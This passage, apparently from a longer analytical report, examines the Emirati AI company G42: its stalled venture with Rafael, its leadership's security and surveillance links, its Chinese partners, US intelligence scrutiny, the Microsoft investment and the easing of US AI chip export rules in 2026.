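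A year later, Edge and Thirdeye still had not settled the terms of their joint venture, and Thirdeye's shareholders were only about to vote on the share purchase, according to Globes' *UAE co Edge confirms investment in Israel's Thirdeye Systems* (2026). It is unclear whether the purchase went through. The case shows that an Emirati–Israeli deal can drag on for a year without either side giving up, but Presight.AI's delay of more than five years is much longer. Thirdeye had to keep its investors informed because its shares trade in Tel Aviv. Rafael's shares do not, so its silence about Presight.AI is weaker evidence of failure than silence from Thirdeye would have been.

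### Air defence in the 2026 war

The war with Iran expanded defence cooperation much more than any of these deals did. The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and over six months of conflict nearly 3,000 missiles and drones targeted the UAE, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East war a boon for UAE defence giant with global ambitions* (2026). The attacks led to many new orders for EDGE.

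On 5 July Israel's transport minister, Miri Regev, confirmed that Israel had sent an Iron Dome system and dozens of troops to the UAE. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel provided UAE with Iron Dome, IDF troops during Iran war* reported that the system intercepted dozens of Iranian missiles. The Russian-language news site Israelinfo (2026) said that Regev was the first Israeli official to publicly admit the deployment, but it doubted the details. According to the site, Iron Dome cannot stop ballistic missiles, so Israel had either sent the longer-range Arrow 3 or was using Iron Dome against drones and cruise missiles.

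If Regev named the right system, Rafael's Iron Dome was defending the UAE five years after Rafael signed with G42. But the Israeli government sent it, and there is no sign that G42 had any part in the decision. By September Israel and the UAE were in talks, alongside the United States, about the sale of an air defence system, according to a Middle East Eye report relayed in Globes' *Israel in talks to sell air defense system to UAE* (2026).

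### Sheikh Tahnoon, DarkMatter and ToTok

G42's leadership is better evidence of its own security ties. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, is a brother of the UAE's president. He oversees national security, sovereign wealth and AI investments, according to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026). He has long had an apparently sincere interest in computing. In 2005 he was paying for Hydra, a chess computer with 32 processors, and he played on it so much that its developers struggled to get a turn, according to Wildcats and Black Sheep's *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*, a reposted profile.

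G42's chairman also oversees the part of the state most likely to want the company's data analysis, so it is hard for outsiders to tell where its commercial work ends. This overlap does not prove that Emirati intelligence can read the medical records G42 handles.

Peng Xiao, the chief executive, came from DarkMatter, an Abu Dhabi cybersecurity company. The Wall Street Journal examined his career in a July 2026 investigation, which Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American* retells at length. Xiao was born in China, studied in Hawaii and became chief technology officer of the American software company MicroStrategy. In 2015 he moved to the UAE to run DarkMatter's AI division. DarkMatter used former employees of the US National Security Agency (NSA) to help the Emirati authorities spy on foreign rivals, activists and journalists. Some of the targets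 were American, and the FBI investigated.

The evidence for the hacking is strong. Nine former members of the team described their work to Reuters, according to Geo News' *Inside the UAE's secret hacking team of American mercenaries*, a reprint of the Reuters investigation. Only Lori Stroud, who had spent a decade at the NSA, agreed to be named. The evidence against Xiao personally is weaker, and neither NDTV nor Nasha Niva accuses him of hacking anyone. DarkMatter had also worked on AI surveillance systems, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, and this work is closer to what Xiao's division did.

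Nasha Niva also writes that Xiao founded G42 on the basis of DarkMatter after DarkMatter closed in 2019. But G42 dates from 2018, so it cannot simply have been DarkMatter under a new name. Another DarkMatter veteran also dealt with Israel. Faisal Al Bannai, who founded the company, ran EDGE when it signed with IAI.

ToTok, a free messaging and calling app, connects G42 to surveillance more directly. In December 2019 The New York Times reported that American officials believed the Emirati government was using the app to track users' conversations and movements. Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. The Associated Press then found G42 listed as the sole shareholder of the company behind the app. ToTok's co-creator, Giacomo Ziani, defended the app and denied knowing that people linked to the project had ties to Emirati intelligence. If the American officials were right, G42 owned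 a spying tool about 16 months before it signed with Rafael.

The publicly listed company Presight sells software that would suit a police force. An investigator could use its TAQ platform to follow one person's movements across a city. That is a reason to ask which agencies use it and under what rules, but readers cannot learn either from a product description.

G42 may also have a link to the armed forces. Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI* describes how the UAE sought American specialists for its military and mentions Analog AI, a firm that G42 launched in Abu Dhabi. This is closer to defence work than anything Rafael and G42 announced, but it concerns Analog AI rather than G42's own staff.

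### The Chinese partners

In April 2021 G42 was working with Israeli, American and Chinese partners. When it signed with Rafael, the American firm Silver Lake had just invested in G42, which was preparing to make millions of doses of Sinopharm's vaccine, as Bloomberg noted at the time. No one had made that vaccine outside China before. G42 had also agreed with the Chinese genomics company BGI to create one of the world's largest Covid-19 testing centres.

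This made commercial sense for a young company, which could get vaccines from China, money from America and engineers from Israel. But Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, supplied G42's technology infrastructure, and the United States had imposed sanctions on Huawei in 2020, alleging close ties to China's military. Fortune (2023), citing the New York Times, reported that by November 2023 Biden administration officials were pressing G42 to cut its ties with such companies and the CIA had issued a classified report on Xiao. NDTV reported that American intelligence believed Beijing was trying to access American technology and AI research through G42.

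Rafael would have faced a similar problem. If Presight.AI had used G42's cloud, its software might have run on Huawei equipment. Israeli export officials, who had blocked AGT's drones a decade earlier, would have had good reason to ask about this. This could plausibly explain why the venture stalled, but no known source confirms it.

The most serious allegation is that G42 gave China technology to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. American intelligence agencies learned of the transfer in 2022, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. FDD (2025), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, names the missiles as the PL-15 and PL-17 and describes the technology as parts for their targeting and flight systems. It presents the transfer as reported and alleged, and does not independently confirm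 it. The intelligence is not public. If the claim is true, G42 was passing military technology to China at about the time it was seeking a partnership with an Israeli missile maker.

### The CIA assessment and the Microsoft deal

The US government considered putting G42 on the Commerce Department's blacklist, which would have cut it off from American technology, but tried persuasion first. In the spring of 2023, Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce official, told Sheikh Tahnoon that the UAE would have to choose between American and Chinese technology. Tahnoon travelled to the United States that June and accepted a list of demands, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners.

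Estevez concluded after another visit that G42 was keeping its word. Others in the administration were less sure, so the White House asked the CIA to investigate. The agency sent Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than two decades of service, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover. He was to examine G42's leaders, partners and security practices, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*. He also became the person who told the Emiratis what Washington wanted.

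Those two jobs conflicted. According to Nasha Niva, when American intelligence found something that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon quietly told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon disappeared. G42 may have fixed the problems, or it may have learned what the Americans could see and hidden the problems better. The removal of $150 million worth of Huawei equipment is more convincing, because it was expensive and Xiao had promised the Americans access to the data centres.

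Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in April 2024 formalized part of the new relationship by contract. The deal included a binding security framework that the companies had developed in consultation with both governments, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Officials in Washington continued to disagree about G42. At a meeting at Tahnoon's house in Virginia that June, Xiao warned that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek could soon threaten America's lead unless the Americans worked with G42. The American officials present argued openly over whether to believe him. DeepSeek's release seven months later made the warning seem more credible, though Xiao had an obvious interest in giving it.

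No known source says that the Rafael agreement changed how much American officials trusted G42. Fortune and The Jerusalem Post mention G42's links with Israel only as background in their accounts of the dispute. Any benefit seems to have been small, since Estevez delivered his ultimatum two years after the signing in Herzliya. As far as the reports show, the Americans asked G42 to break with China, and a venture with Israel did not meet that demand.

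### American chip approvals

The Biden administration let the UAE receive advanced AI chips under strict conditions, which the Trump administration loosened. A framework of May 2025 reportedly allowed the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said the first batch arrived in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. G42 had won approval for chip exports in November 2025 and promised to run the chips under its own compliance system, according to *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

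On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement altogether for G42 and its cloud company Core42, in the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The department's stated reasons were largely military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the UAE's support for American operations against Iran and its commitment to stop the diversion of sensitive technology. The rule also moved the UAE into a favoured group of countries that includes NATO members but not Israel, as Freifeld (2026) noted in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*.

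The rule treats G42 more cautiously than it treats the Emirati state.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Eligible military and dual-use goods without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | Until 6 April 2027 | No |
| State-owned companies | Only if listed separately | Only if listed separately |

The list does not name EDGE or the publicly traded Presight. G42 and Core42 will lose their approval in April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" or the department approves them again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the rule does not define that phrase. Moving the headquarters to America might meet the requirement and leave Sheikh Tahnoon in charge, while a sale to American owners would not leave him in charge. The department has promised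 to decide new applications within 30 days, according to Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* (2026).

### A controllable partner or a risk

Supporters of cooperation argue that refusing the UAE would push it towards Beijing, while selling to it gives Washington some control. G42's behaviour since 2023 mostly supports this argument. To get American chips, the company removed Huawei equipment, accepted outside checks and took a Microsoft executive onto its board. Probably nothing else would have persuaded it to make these changes.

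Critics answer that chips and AI systems have military and intelligence uses, and that a company can resume old ties once it has what it wants. They also question the motives behind the approvals. Days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Tahnoon and his partners pledged $500 million to World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, according to Nasha Niva. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said that Tahnoon had secretly bought 49% of the company. In a report, the committee's Democratic staff called Xiao "shadowy" and noted that he gave up his American citizenship. The timing looks bad, but it does not show that the money led to the approvals, and the UAE's help against Iran gave Washington another motive.

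The supporters have the better case on China, because G42 did change its suppliers under pressure, but their case is weaker on surveillance. The demands described in these reports were meant to keep American technology away from Beijing, and they would do little to protect an Emirati journalist whose own government was using G42's software to follow her. Washington has also given up some of its control. While G42 needed licences, officials could debate each one, but a former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new rule doesn't allow that debate. The April 2027 expiry date gives officials one more chance to set conditions, and the Commerce Department can extend it by issuing a notice.
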